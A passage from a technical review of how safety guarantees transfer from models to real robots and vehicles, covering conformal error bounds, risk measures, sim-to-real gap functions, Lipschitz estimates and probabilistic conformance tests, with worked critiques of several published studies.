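An (ε, δ) bound doesn't limit how bad the remaining runs can be. In 5% of runs, the distance might exceed 0.21 m by a centimetre or by ten metres. Qin and colleagues therefore give a second version of the theorem for risk measures, which summarize the bad end of a distribution in one number. The value-at-risk at level 95% is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below in at least 95% of runs. For a continuous distribution, the conditional value-at-risk at that level is the average loss in the worst 5% of runs.

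If R is a suitable risk measure, then

R(−hardware margin) ≤ R(−model margin) + H · R(distance).

The theorem requires a subadditive risk measure, meaning that the risk of a sum is never more than the sum of the risks. Qin and colleagues state that both measures are subadditive. The conditional value-at-risk is, but the value-at-risk in general is not, and the theorem can fail for it. Suppose the model cart clears the wall by 0.40 m, except in 4% of runs, when it clears it by 0.10 m. In a different 4% of runs, the hardware cart comes 0.30 m closer to the wall than the model cart does. In the remaining runs, the two clearances are equal. The value-at-risk of the distance between model and hardware at level 95% is then zero, so the theorem would guarantee the hardware a clearance of 0.40 m in 95% of runs, but the hardware clears the wall by only 0.10 m in 8% of runs.

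With the conditional value-at-risk, the bound is correct but pessimistic. The model's clearance averages 0.16 m in its worst 5% of runs, and the distance averages 0.24 m in its own worst 5%. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the hardware's clearance averages at least −0.08 m in its worst 5%, while the actual average is 0.10 m. In an F-16 study by Qin and colleagues, the corresponding figures were a margin of 62 above the minimum altitude and a distance of 200. The bound therefore guaranteed only that the second aircraft's margin was at least −138, while its actual margin was also 62.

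Estimating an average over rare runs also takes a lot of data. The formula Qin and colleagues use assumes the distance can't exceed some cap. For 1,000 runs, a level of 95% and a failure probability of 5%, it adds a correction of 64% of the cap to the estimate, which is 0.64 m for a cap of 1 m. Reducing the correction to 0.05 m would take about 164,000 runs. Qin and colleagues suggest clipping larger distances to the cap, but this removes the extreme deviations the measure was meant to capture.

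### The worst permitted input

Some inputs have no known distribution, for example because a user or an attacker chooses them. For this case, Qin and colleagues require that the largest distance over all permitted inputs be at most ε with probability 1 − δ. They check it in four steps:

1. Choose a grid of inputs so that every permitted input is within κ of a grid point.
2. Make paired runs at each grid point and compute its conformal bound for δ.
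3. Take the largest of these bounds, Z.
4. Add Lκ, where L is the most that the distance can change per unit of input.

According to their theorem, Z + Lκ bounds the distance for all inputs at once with probability 1 − δ. Their proof shows this only for each input separately, then extends the bound to the largest distance over all inputs without a valid argument.

Suppose a cart can take any of 25 routes, and at any time exactly one of them, chosen at random, has a slippery patch. On each route the model is exact in 96% of runs, so with enough runs every route's 95% bound is zero. The grid can contain all 25 routes, so the correction Lκ is also zero. But one route always has a large error, so the largest distance over all routes always exceeds the bound.

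Adding up the failure probabilities across the grid points fixes the argument. If the total failure probability for 25 grid points may be at most 5%, each point is allowed 0.2% and needs at least 499 runs. Qin and colleagues used 25 cells with 650 runs in each for their Dubins-car experiment, so they could have taken the largest distance in every cell to get a valid bound for the grid.

The weaker result is enough if someone fixes the input before the run without knowing what the noise will be. It doesn't cover an input that responds to the noise, such as a driver steering towards the slippery patch.

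The theorem also requires the constant L, which is rarely known. Qin and colleagues estimate it by drawing random pairs of inputs, dividing the difference in distance by the difference in input, and taking a conformal bound on these slopes. That bound applies to the next random pair, but L has to bound the steepest slope anywhere. If the distance rises steeply in only 1% of the input range, the sampled pairs may easily miss that region, so even the largest sampled slope could be too low to use as L.

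In the experiment, Z was 0.756 and Lκ was 0.069, for a total of 0.825. At least 99.9% of new runs stayed within this bound, compared with a target of 90%. But each new run had one random starting position, so the test measured coverage for random inputs instead of the worst one. The paper's grid spacing, κ = 0.02, is also too small. The starting positions fill a square of side 1, and each of the 25 equal cells is 0.2 wide, so some positions are at least 0.1 from the nearest grid point. With the correct spacing, the correction Lκ would be at least five times as large.

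Qin and colleagues did not change the theorem, its proof or the remark about value-at-risk in the version they published at the 2023 *Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design* conference.

### Pairing two noisy systems

When both systems are noisy, a paired run shares the starting state and the commands but not the noise. The distance between the two runs then includes both systems' noise as well as the model's error. Suppose a cart is equally likely to stop at any point in a zone 1 m long, and its model has the same distribution. Although the model is perfect, the two stop more than 0.78 m apart in 5% of pairs.

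If the model always stops in the middle of the zone, the 95% bound falls to 0.475 m, because the model no longer adds noise of its own. A noiseless model can therefore be better than a more realistic one for estimating a distance.

Engineers can tighten the bound further if the proof covers every disturbance that the model permits. They can then compare each hardware trace with the closest trace that the model can produce, since the proof applies to that trace too. In the example, this reduces the distance to zero. The conformal bound remains valid because they apply the same procedure to every run. But this comparison doesn't work if the model's requirement holds only with some probability. The closest traces may be unusual, so a margin that 95% of ordinary model runs achieve may not hold for 95% of traces selected this way.

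### Comparing distributions

Engineers could also compare the distributions of the two systems' traces instead of pairing the runs. Qin and colleagues argue against using a divergence for this comparison, which measures how differently two distributions weight the same outcomes. In their first example, one system always outputs 0 and the other always outputs ε, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite however small ε is. In their second, both outputs follow the same uniform distribution over a wide range, and the divergence is zero even though paired outputs can be far apart.

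The first example is a good objection to using a divergence, which may treat a cart that is always 1 mm from its model as a completely different system, even though the difference is harmless. The second example counts against pairing at least as much, because it is the same as the perfect model of the stopping cart. Two systems with the same distribution of traces meet every requirement with the same probability, so any such probability proved for one holds for the other. Neither example is an objection to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is ε in the first case and zero in the second.

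Araujo, Mousavi and Nejati (2025), in *Temporal and Spatial Fault Detection for Connected Cyber-Physical Systems*, compare distributions while tolerating delays. They run each system 50 times on the same input and fit a normal distribution to its outputs at each moment. Two systems conform if every such distribution f has a partner g in the other system, at most τ earlier or later, with

½ ∫ (√f − √g)² ≤ ε.

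This quantity, which they call the Hellinger distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It is (τ, ε)-closeness applied to distributions instead of values.

They tested the method on a simulated convoy of five vehicles, inserting faults into the model or directly into its output. With tests from a genetic algorithm, their method caught 85 of 90 faulty versions of the model and raised no false alarms on 10 harmless ones. A version of the method by Qin and colleagues caught 79 and raised four false alarms. The difference was larger for brief spikes in the output, where their method caught 82 and the Qin version caught 65. For oscillations, both methods caught 88.

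Araujo and colleagues tested the competing method using distance integrated over the whole run, which was bound to do badly on spikes. The definition by Qin and colleagues allows any distance, and their transfer experiments use the largest pointwise error, which would register a spike in full. They also use the Skorokhod distance, which tolerates delays. The comparison by Araujo and colleagues is good evidence against using integrated error, but it doesn't settle whether to compare traces or distributions.

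The Hellinger threshold ε is also hard to relate to a requirement. Araujo and colleagues took a tolerance of 0.5 m/s² from experts and set ε to 0.5, although ε has no units. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, ε = 0.5 allows the averages to differ by about 2.4 standard deviations. The allowed error therefore grows with the system's noise, from 2.4 cm for a cart whose position has a standard deviation of 1 cm across runs to 2.4 m for one with a standard deviation of 1 m.

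Like reachset conformance, the method checks each moment separately, so it can't show whether individual carts in a corridor change sides. This makes it more useful for detecting faults, its intended purpose, than for transferring a proof.

### When future runs differ from past ones

All of these bounds assume that the new run arises in the same way as the recorded ones. Many data sets contain less information than their size suggests because the runs share conditions. Suppose engineers make ten runs on each of ten days, and the distance depends mostly on the day's temperature. The 100 runs then provide little more information than ten runs on separate days would. The engineers can treat each day's largest distance as one observation, and the largest of these ten bounds all ten runs on a new day with probability 10/11, or about 91%.

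This problem may affect the spacecraft study by Qin and colleagues, which combined 100 starting states with 100 noise samples to get 10,000 runs. They used 7,000 runs to compute the bound and 3,000 to test it. Unless they made sure that no starting state appeared in both sets, most of the states in the test had already contributed to the bound, so the 97% coverage is weak evidence of how well the bound holds for a new starting state.

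For the KUKA robot, *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* draws short windows from 34 recorded trajectories as test cases. The bound holds for new windows from the same 34 trajectories. For a trajectory the robot has never followed, the number of independent observations is closer to 34 than to the 200 windows used in each fit.

Engineers often design tests instead of drawing them at random. The paper notes that its bounds then hold for the distribution the design procedure produces, which may differ from the one in operation. A test plan full of hard turns probably gives a large, cautious bound, but the probability that it holds in ordinary driving is unknown. Searching for the worst input is a more serious problem, because each test depends on the results of earlier ones and the distances are no longer exchangeable.

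Tuning causes a similar problem. If engineers adjust the model's friction until it fits 99 runs, the distances on those runs are smaller than they will be on the next one. They need to compute the bound from separate runs that they didn't use in the fit. The same applies if they keep revising the model until the largest distance falls below 0.25 m, because the runs they used to decide when to stop are not an independent check.

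If a bearing wears so that the distance grows slightly with every run, the distance on the next run will always exceed the largest past distance, no matter how many runs engineers make. If they know that wear adds at most 0.05 m before the next service, they can add 0.05 m to the bound.

### Bounds that allow for a shift

Some changes make bad runs more common rather than making every run slightly worse. Suppose the test track was never icy, but ice will affect up to 3% of runs in operation. In the worst case, the distance exceeds the bound on every icy run. To keep the overall failure probability at 5%, engineers have to reduce the failure probability on the other runs to about 2%, which takes 49 test runs instead of 19. If ice could affect 5% of runs or more, no number of test runs without ice would be enough.

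If the tests included ice, but ice is up to twice as common in operation, the failure probability can at most double. To keep it within 5% in operation, engineers need a bound that fails in at most 2.5% of runs under test conditions, which takes 39 runs.

Robust conformal methods generalize this reasoning. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) assumes that the distribution of real traces lies within a chosen limit of the simulated one, measured by an f-divergence such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the total variation distance. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The icy runs shift the distribution by at most 3% in this distance. The method then uses a higher quantile of the simulated errors, so that the bound holds for every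 distribution within the chosen limit. This guarantee is again an average over possible data sets.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) addresses the related problem of predicting during a run whether the system will violate its requirement. An earlier method from the same group bounded the predictor's errors using conformal prediction, which works only if conditions stay the same.

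The higher quantile makes the bound larger, but choosing the permitted shift is usually the harder part, because the simulated traces don't show how different the real ones are. Small, consistent errors also make divergences large, as with the cart that is always 1 mm off, so a limit on the divergence between whole traces may have to be so large that no finite bound remains. Limiting the shift in the distribution of distances is less demanding, since two sets of traces can differ in many ways that don't affect the distance.

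To estimate the shift from data, engineers need runs under the new conditions. If they can make 19 such runs, they can compute a 95% bound directly from them without knowing the shift.

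## Error bounds that vary with state and input

A single error bound has to cover the states where the model is worst, so it is looser than necessary where the model is much better. A drone's model may be accurate in high hover but poor near the ground, where the airflow under the rotors adds thrust. Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Effect-Aware Modeling and Control for Multicopters*, measured this on quadrotors and described the extra thrust as a fraction g₂/(h² + g₁) of the rotors' total, where h is the height and g₁ and g₂ are constants. They also found a torque that levels a tilted drone. According to *Hoverflie* (2026), ground effect is strongest at heights of one to two rotor radii, and with several rotors it can persist up to five radii.

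Suppose the extra thrust near the ground is 20% of a drone's weight. A model that omits it gets the drone's acceleration wrong by about 2 m/s² there but is almost exact at 50 m. With a single error bound, the verifier has to allow for an acceleration error of 2 m/s² at every height.

For the cart with 10% too much drag, the enlarged model allowed a disturbance of up to 0.091 at every speed x, but the true error is 0.1x, so the bound |w| ≤ 0.1|x| is enough. Suppose the motor switches off at 0.5 m/s and the cart has to slow to 0.05 m/s within 3 s. With the constant bound, the cart in the enlarged model can stay above 0.091 m/s forever. With the varying bound, its speed is at most 0.034 m/s after 3 s and keeps falling toward zero, so even a stability property carries over.

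For a system that runs in time steps, let f(x, u) be the model's next state and f̂(x, u) the hardware's. A gap function γ bounds the one-step prediction error for each state variable i:

|f̂ᵢ(x, u) − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u) for all permitted states x and inputs u.

Engineers add a disturbance of this size to the model, then verify or redesign the controller against the enlarged model. If γ bounds the error everywhere, this gives simulation conformance, and the verifier computes how the one-step errors build up under feedback.

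### A constant gap measured on real robots

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) used one number for the whole state space, but they measured it on hardware. They worked with a quadruped and with the Robotarium, a remotely accessible testbed of small wheeled robots. The model for both was a unicycle, whose state is its position and heading. They sampled the gap as follows:

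1. Choose a random position, drive the robot to within 0.1 m of it and record the state.
2. Choose a random speed and turning rate, and send that command.
3. After one model step (0.033 s for the Robotarium, 0.1 s for the quadruped), record the distance between the robot's state and the model's prediction.
4. Hold the command for 50 steps on the Robotarium or one second on the quadruped, so that the next sample is nearly independent of this one.
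5. Repeat, and take the largest distance as the gap.

The usual formula for the largest of n samples gives 99.5% coverage at 95% confidence for the bound from 600 Robotarium samples, and 97% coverage at the same confidence for the bound from 100 quadruped samples. The gap determined from the Robotarium samples was 0.198. At least 99.5% of 2,400 observations were below this value, but those observations included the 600 used to determine it.

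At every step, the uncertain model adds a disturbance drawn uniformly from a ball whose radius is the gap. Akella and colleagues simulated this model in random scenarios of up to 200 steps. The Robotarium scenarios had ten fixed obstacles, three moving ones and three possible goals, and the quadruped's had five fixed obstacles and one goal. A crash scored −1, and any other run scored the distance travelled along the shortest path to a goal. With 95% confidence, a new random scenario has at least a 99% chance of scoring no lower than the lowest score in 300 simulated scenarios.

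They tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot before choosing one. Trying many sets makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, but they also ran the final controllers in 20,000 scenarios, which largely removes this worry. On hardware, all 40 Robotarium runs and all 10 quadruped runs succeeded. If the runs were independent, these results are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure rates of up to about 7% for the Robotarium and 26% for the quadruped.

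The link between simulation and hardware is weaker than the two percentages suggest, because the simulated disturbances are random and independent, whereas real model error is often systematic. If a cart's position shifts by a random amount of up to 0.01 m per step, the shifts mostly cancel, and after 200 steps their sum is typically about 0.08 m. If the cart instead drifts 0.01 m in the same direction at every step, it ends up 2 m off. Both errors satisfy the same one-step bound, and only a worst-case analysis of the uncertain model would cover both.

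The gap also combines metres and radians. A Robotarium robot travels at most 0.0066 m in one step, but the uncertain model allows jumps of 0.198 m. Most of the measured gap is probably heading error, since *The Robotarium* (2016) reports an average difference of only 5 mm between simulation and hardware. Separate bounds for position and heading would avoid these jumps.

### Fitting a gap function on a grid

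Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, let the bound depend on state and input. They treat a detailed simulator as the real system, and none of their data come from hardware. For each state variable, they look for the function γ and the number η that solve

minimize η subject to γ(x, u) ≤ η and |f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u) for all x and u.

There are infinitely many states, so they proceed in steps:

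1. Lay a grid over the state space so that every permitted state is within ε of a grid point, and restrict the inputs to a finite list.
2. From each grid point, run the model and the simulator for one step with each input.
3. Write γ as a weighted sum of chosen functions, such as x₁², x₁x₂ and u, and find weights that satisfy the constraints at the grid points. This is a linear program.
4. Add (L₁ + L₂)ε to the result, where L₁ is a Lipschitz constant for the error and L₂ is one for the fitted function.

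The last step covers the states between grid points. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes the error by at most L₁ε and the fitted function by at most L₂ε, so adding both amounts to the function keeps it above the error. The argument involves no randomness, so Sangeerth and colleagues speak of "100% correctness guarantees". The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the Lipschitz constants, which they estimate from data.

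The pendulum example, simulated in PyBullet, has two state variables and 25 possible torques. Reducing ε from 0.011 to 0.0022 lowered the largest bound on the angle error from 0.0172 to 0.0048 rad, and on the speed error from 0.203 to 0.056 rad/s. The finest grid needs about 41,000 states, or a million combinations of state and torque. Data collection and optimization took 1.9 hours in simulation. On a real pendulum, the tests alone would take four months at ten seconds each.

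The simulated pendulum left its permitted range of 0 to 0.2 rad under a controller designed for the model alone, but stayed within it under a controller designed with the gap function. When the experiment was repeated in the simulator Gazebo with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, the robot hit an obstacle under the first kind of controller and reached its target under the second.

However, the optimization problem minimizes only the largest value of γ, so the constant function equal to the largest sampled error is always an optimal solution. Minimizing the average of γ over the grid instead would favor smaller bounds where the model is accurate, and the program would still be linear.

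### A neural network for the gap

The 2024 method also depends on a good choice of functions. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. Training penalizes any violation of the two constraints on a grid of states and inputs, and another term keeps the network's Lipschitz constant below a chosen limit. The paper uses bisection to search for the smallest workable η. The added correction serves the same purpose as before but also covers inputs between grid points. Like the earlier guarantee, this one is deterministic but relies on an estimated Lipschitz constant for the error.

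One case study, again in Gazebo, is a robot with mecanum wheels, which let it move sideways. The network had 400 hidden neurons and a Lipschitz limit of 10, and data collection and optimization took about a day and a half. The fitted bound on the error along the first axis was at most 0.11 m, but the correction added about 0.20 m, of which 0.17 m came from the network's Lipschitz limit.

The constant 0.11 m would have done better. It satisfies the same constraints, and its Lipschitz constant is zero, so its correction is only about 0.025 m. The total of about 0.135 m is below the neural bound at every grid point, because the neural bound's correction alone is 0.20 m. A steeper function can follow the error more closely, but it needs a finer grid to keep the correction small.

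### Bounding the average next state

Both methods assume that the simulator always gives the same response to the same state and input. Sangeerth and colleagues (2026) run the simulator 1,000 times for each combination of state and input, and bound the difference between the average next state and the one the model predicts. The linear program is the same except for an allowance, δ₁, for error in the average. A second allowance, δ₂, covers the states between grid points, in addition to the Lipschitz correction.

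The probability comes from Chebyshev's inequality. If the variance of the next state is at most M, the average of N runs misses the true mean by more than δ with probability at most M/(δ²N). For the TurtleBot's position, M is 0.007, so the bound is 0.28% when δ is 0.05 m. (The paper gives δ as 0.01 m, but its probabilities and gap functions both fit 0.05 m.) Subtracting the sum of the failure probabilities for all three state variables from 100% gives the stated guarantee of 95.95%. For a pendulum in PyBullet, the guarantee is 93.8%.

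Chebyshev's inequality applies to one combination of state and input at a time, but the linear program uses all of them. Over 1,000 combinations, a failure probability of 0.28% allows almost three wrong averages. The proof extends the bound to every state without accounting for these failures, much as Qin and colleagues did for the worst permitted input. Sangeerth and colleagues mention sub-Gaussian analysis as future work. It could help because the failure probability for such noise falls exponentially with the number of runs, so the sum over a large grid can stay small.

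A bound on the average also gives little information about any single run. If half of a robot's runs hit the left post of a gate and half hit the right post, the average path goes through the middle. The test results are better evidence than this bound. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs from the starting point where the old one had 44. If the runs were independent, its collision rate from that point is below 0.3% at 95% confidence.

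### Bounds larger than the motion

The bounds are very large compared with how far each system can move in one step:

| Case study | Source of the "real" data | Farthest movement in one step | Bound on one-step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotarium, 2022 | Hardware | 0.0066 m | 0.198 (metres and radians combined) |
| Pendulum angle, 2024 | PyBullet | 0.0025 rad | about 0.0076 rad, as printed |
| TurtleBot position, 2024 | Gazebo | 0.01 m | about 0.063 m |
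| Mecanum robot, first axis, 2025 | Gazebo | 0.30 m | 0.20 to 0.31 m |
| TurtleBot position, 2026 | Gazebo | 0.01 m | about 0.112 m |

The printed bound for the 2024 pendulum allows a disturbance to raise the angle by 0.0075 rad at every step, while the pendulum can move back by at most 0.0025 rad per step. The enlarged model can therefore leave the permitted range within 40 steps, whatever the controller does. The TurtleBots have the same problem, since a disturbance can push them into an obstacle faster than they can drive away. No controller could be proven safe in the worst case under these gap functions, so the synthesis presumably used smaller disturbances than those printed in the papers. The successful simulations are useful as tests, but they don't show that the printed guarantees led to safe controllers.

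In the 2026 TurtleBot study, the two allowances for averaging make up 0.10 m of the 0.112 m. In the other studies, the correction for states between grid points is usually the largest part. A finer grid shrinks this correction but soon requires too many simulations. The 2024 TurtleBot has three state variables and 441 inputs, so a full grid at the stated ε needs about 280 billion combinations of state and input. To test them all in the reported 7.3 hours, Gazebo would have had to compute ten million steps per second. Perhaps Sangeerth and colleagues used the fact that a robot behaves the same everywhere on a flat floor, which would reduce the number to about 280,000.

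Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, avoid the grid by training a network to predict the size and direction of the model's error at each state and input. This gives an ellipsoid around the predicted next state. Conformal prediction then scales the ellipsoids using separate data, giving more weight to data from nearby states. The bound holds even if the network's predictions are inaccurate, but poor predictions make the ellipsoids unnecessarily large. The guarantee also loses some coverage when the error distribution changes between states, and bounding that loss requires an assumption about how fast the distribution changes.

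They compared the varying bound with a constant one on a simulated car. Where the model had training data, the average closest distances to the obstacle were almost identical, at 1.21 and 1.20 m. When the car had to cross a region without training data, the varying bound kept it further from the obstacle, at 1.46 m instead of 1.38 m. The varying bound had no failures in ten runs and the constant bound had one, but this difference is too small to be strong evidence.

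*Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) tests constant error bounds on a real drone. The drone flew circles and stayed within a tracking bound computed from two constant error levels. But the data for those levels came from a learned model of the drone, so the flights tested the bound but did not supply the calibration data needed to justify it.

### A bound per step and a bound per run

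If a one-step error bound has 99% coverage and steps are independent, it holds throughout only 37% of 100-step runs (0.99¹⁰⁰). Real steps are seldom independent. If the large errors all occur in the same few runs, for instance because one run in a hundred has a flat tyre, the bound may hold throughout 99% of runs. If they are spread out, every run may contain one, so 99% coverage per step does not by itself guarantee that the bound holds throughout any 100-step run.

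If the steps are independent, the chance that the error stays within the bound for all 200 steps is again 37% for the Robotarium, with 99.5% coverage per step, and 0.2% for the quadruped, with 97%. An error above the bound doesn't necessarily cause a crash, which may be why all the hardware runs succeeded. But the 99% figure from the simulated scenarios can't be applied to the robots as it stands.

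One solution is to divide the permitted failure probability among the steps. Srinivasan and colleagues plan 15 steps ahead and allow each a failure probability of 0.1/15, so the whole plan fails with probability at most 10%, apart from the loss due to changing errors. This works whether or not the steps are independent, but it takes more data. For 99% coverage over a 200-step run, each step may fail with probability at most 0.005%. Using the largest sample as the bound then takes about 60,000 samples for 95% confidence, a hundred times the Robotarium's 600.

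Treating a whole run as one sample is usually more efficient. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) does this for state-estimation errors, using the largest error in each run, and *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) bounds model error over a whole finite run. To do the same with a varying bound, engineers compute the largest ratio of the actual error to γ(x, u) in each run. If the largest ratio across 99 runs is 1.3, then 1.3γ bounds the error throughout a new run with probability 99%, averaged over possible data sets.

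The new run has to come from the same closed loop, though, and engineers often want a gap function so that they can redesign the controller, which changes the loop. A per-step bound has the same problem. The Robotarium's bound may fail for 0.5% of the sampled states and commands. If those are the sharpest turns and a new controller turns sharply all the time, the bound could fail at almost every step, so engineers still need new runs after the redesign.

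### Steep errors and missing states

Like the method by Qin and colleagues, the grid methods need a limit on how steeply the error changes, but slopes estimated from samples may miss the steepest part. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) notes that, unless every point is sampled, data can give only a lower confidence bound on a Lipschitz constant.

*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) adds an assumption about the function near its steepest point and derives how many random samples are enough for a good estimate of the Lipschitz constant. For a function of n variables, halving the tolerance multiplies the number of samples by 2²ⁿ⁻¹, which is 32 for three variables and about eight million for the 12 state variables of a typical drone model. A Lipschitz constant derived from physics would be more reliable, if the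 physics is known well enough.

At an impact, there is no finite constant to estimate. Suppose a ball falls at 10 m/s, the time step is 0.01 s, and the real floor is 1 mm higher than the model's. If the ball starts the step between 0.100 and 0.101 m above the model's floor, the real ball bounces within the step and the model ball doesn't, so their velocities differ by about 20 m/s. Just outside this band, the velocity error is close to zero. A grid with points 1 cm apart will probably miss the band. Engineers who know where contact happens can set a large bound there by hand and keep a small one elsewhere.

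The sampled bound from Akella and colleagues does not require continuity, which matters for a quadruped because its feet hit the floor at every stride. The grid methods handle ground effect more easily, because a drone's extra thrust near the ground changes smoothly with height until touchdown.

A gap function also requires measuring every variable in x. The error may depend on variables the model leaves out as well. For example, the quadruped's next position depends on where its legs are, which the unicycle model doesn't represent, so the same position, heading and command can produce different errors, and γ has to cover the largest. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* lets the controller use estimated states but requires the true states for calibration. In a laboratory, a motion-capture system might provide these.

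In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) use camera images instead of measured states. A network compresses the images into a list of numbers, and the error bounds vary with those numbers and the robot's action. In simulation, their planner kept a rope held by two robot arms clear of an obstacle in every run, while the same planner without constraints did so in 54% of runs. They moved a real rope using only the planner without error bounds. The guarantee applies to the compressed numbers, so a second network has to detect from them whether the rope is touching the obstacle. They calibrate that network with labelled images from the simulator.

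Some states are too dangerous to sample. Sampling them could mean tilting a drone by 60 degrees at a height of 20 cm thousands of times, or driving a cart at full speed 10 cm from a wall. Engineers can test such states in a simulator, but the simulator's own error there remains unmeasured. They can also rule out these states by requiring the verified controller to keep the enlarged model within the region they sampled. Nath and colleagues impose this kind of constraint on their planner. The proof then has to show that the system never leaves the region, because there is no error bound outside it.

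## Comparing how well model and hardware meet a specification

The methods described so far require the hardware to move roughly as the model does, or the model to include every behaviour of the hardware. Some tasks need much less. Suppose a drone has to fly past a pillar. The model always passes on the left and the hardware always on the right, and each gets past without touching the pillar in 97% of runs. The traces are metres apart, so a bound on the distance between them is useless, but the model still gives the correct success rate for the hardware.

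### Equal probabilities of meeting a requirement

Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, define conformance this way for systems that behave randomly. Two systems conform for a set of STL requirements if, for every requirement φ in the set,

|Prob(model satisfies φ) − Prob(hardware satisfies φ)| < c,

where c is a tolerance that the engineers choose. If the model meets φ with probability p, the hardware meets it with probability above p − c.

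The set is usually a single formula with a free parameter, such as "stop within τ seconds" for every τ. A later deadline is never harder to meet, so the probability of meeting it rises with τ and traces out the cumulative distribution of the stopping time. Conformance for infinitely many formulas then comes down to one number, the largest vertical gap between two curves. Statisticians know it from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The procedure is as follows:

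1. Run each system a few more times.
2. Compute λ, the largest gap between the two observed curves.
3. Compute the confidence, approximately 1 − 2 exp(−2(λ − c)² · mn/(m + n)), where m and n are the numbers of runs so far.
4. If the confidence is still below the target, go back to step 1. Otherwise report that the systems conform if λ < c, and that they don't if λ > c.

The test ends quickly when λ is far from c and slowly when it is close. Wang and colleagues tried values of c from 0.05 to 0.4 at 95% and 99% confidence:

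| Systems compared | Requirement | Gap at the end | Samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and simplified engine models | Fuel mixture reaches its working range by time τ | 1.00 | 8 to 39 | Never conform |
| Lane-keeping by optimization, or by a network with 30 neurons per layer | Sideways error falls below a limit by time τ | 0.98 to 1.00 | 8 to 43 | Never conform |
| The same, with 45 neurons per layer | The same | 0.35 to 0.42 | 73 to 10,000 | Conform only for c = 0.4 |
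| Detailed and averaged models of a solar power plant | Voltage error stays below γ | 0.94 to 1.00 | 8 to 39 | Never conform |

All of these compare one model with another, so they provide no evidence about hardware. Wang and colleagues conclude that a large enough network can replace the optimizing controller, which seems too generous. A c of 0.4 would allow the optimizing controller to meet a deadline in 90% of runs and the network in barely more than 50%. The gap was 0.31 with 60 neurons per layer and 0.35 with 300, so larger networks didn't help much.

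A gap of 1 can also be harmless. If the model cart always stops after 2.0 s and the hardware cart after 2.1 s, the model always meets a deadline of 2.05 s and the hardware never does, so the gap is 1. This doesn't matter if the required deadline is 3 s, because both carts always stop in time. Engineers who care about only one deadline should compare the probabilities for that deadline.

The test is flawed because its confidence formula assumes a number of runs fixed in advance, but the procedure recomputes the confidence after every batch and stops as soon as it is high enough. Each check is another chance to stop because of a fluke. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, point out that stopping rules of this kind invalidate fixed-sample tests. One repair is to allow an error probability of only 5%/(t(t + 1)) at the tth check, which adds up to 5% over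 all checks. This would probably change few of the results above, since most of the gaps were close to 1.

### Agreement on one requirement and silence on the rest

Suppose people are standing to the right of the pillar, and the drone must also keep away from them. The model always meets this requirement and the hardware never does, a difference that their equal success rates at getting past the pillar did not reveal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that two conforming systems may behave very differently on specifications outside the chosen set. The exception is a requirement that follows logically from one in the set. For example, hardware that stays 0.40 m from the wall in 97% of runs also stays 0.30 m away in at least 97%.

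A model and its hardware can meet each of two requirements equally often and still differ in how often they meet both at once. Suppose the simulated drone and the real one each get past the pillar in half of their runs and land on time in half. The model might do both in the same runs, and so meet both requirements half the time, while the hardware lands on time only in the runs where it fails to get past the pillar, and so never meets both.

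The model and the hardware can also fail at the same rate for different reasons. The model might fail only in strong wind and the hardware only in poor light, each in 3% of runs. If more of the flights took place at dusk, the hardware would fail more often than the model.

If engineers have already proved that the model satisfies a property, comparing the model's and the hardware's probabilities of satisfying it adds nothing to an ordinary hardware test. The model's probability is 1, so the difference is the hardware's failure rate, which engineers can only find by running the hardware. The margin by which each run meets the specification is more informative, because it varies even among successful runs.

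### Bounding the drop in margin for a walking robot

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, compare margins on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. The robot receives a command to walk at a speed between −0.2 and 0.3 m/s. For the first half-second it must not overshoot that speed by more than a set amount, and for the next second it must stay within a set tolerance of it. The margin is the smaller of the two clearances. The evaluation has two steps:

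1. In simulation, find the command with the lowest expected margin, m.
2. With the robot and the simulator, find the command with the largest expected absolute difference between their margins, g.

For every command, the robot's expected margin is then at least m − g, by the same subtraction as for the cart's clearance.

Both steps use Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, then tries the command whose result could plausibly be most extreme. It stops once the uncertainty about that result is small enough. The guarantee depends on two constants that the engineers supply, one limiting how irregularly the result varies with the command and one limiting the noise. Akella and colleagues repeated the simulated search 120 times, with six values of the first constant, and the answers differed by at most 0.009. So the search is repeatable, though this doesn't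 show that the constants suit the real robot.

The lowest simulated margin was 0.014. The gap was 0.105 in the laboratory and 0.127 on a ramp of about four degrees, and the gaps on grass and sand fell between these values. Subtracting the gap from the lowest simulated margin gives a lower bound of −0.091 in the laboratory and −0.113 on the ramp. In the worst laboratory test, walking forward at full speed, the robot's margin was −0.045, probably because its battery was running down.

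A negative lower bound is compatible with success, so the theorem does not justify expecting failure in all four places, although Akella and colleagues say it does. The theorem also limits how far the true minimum can lie from the bound, but that limit is 2g plus the search tolerances, or about 0.23, so the laboratory minimum could have been as high as 0.14. The failed run, rather than the theorem, shows that the gait is inadequate.

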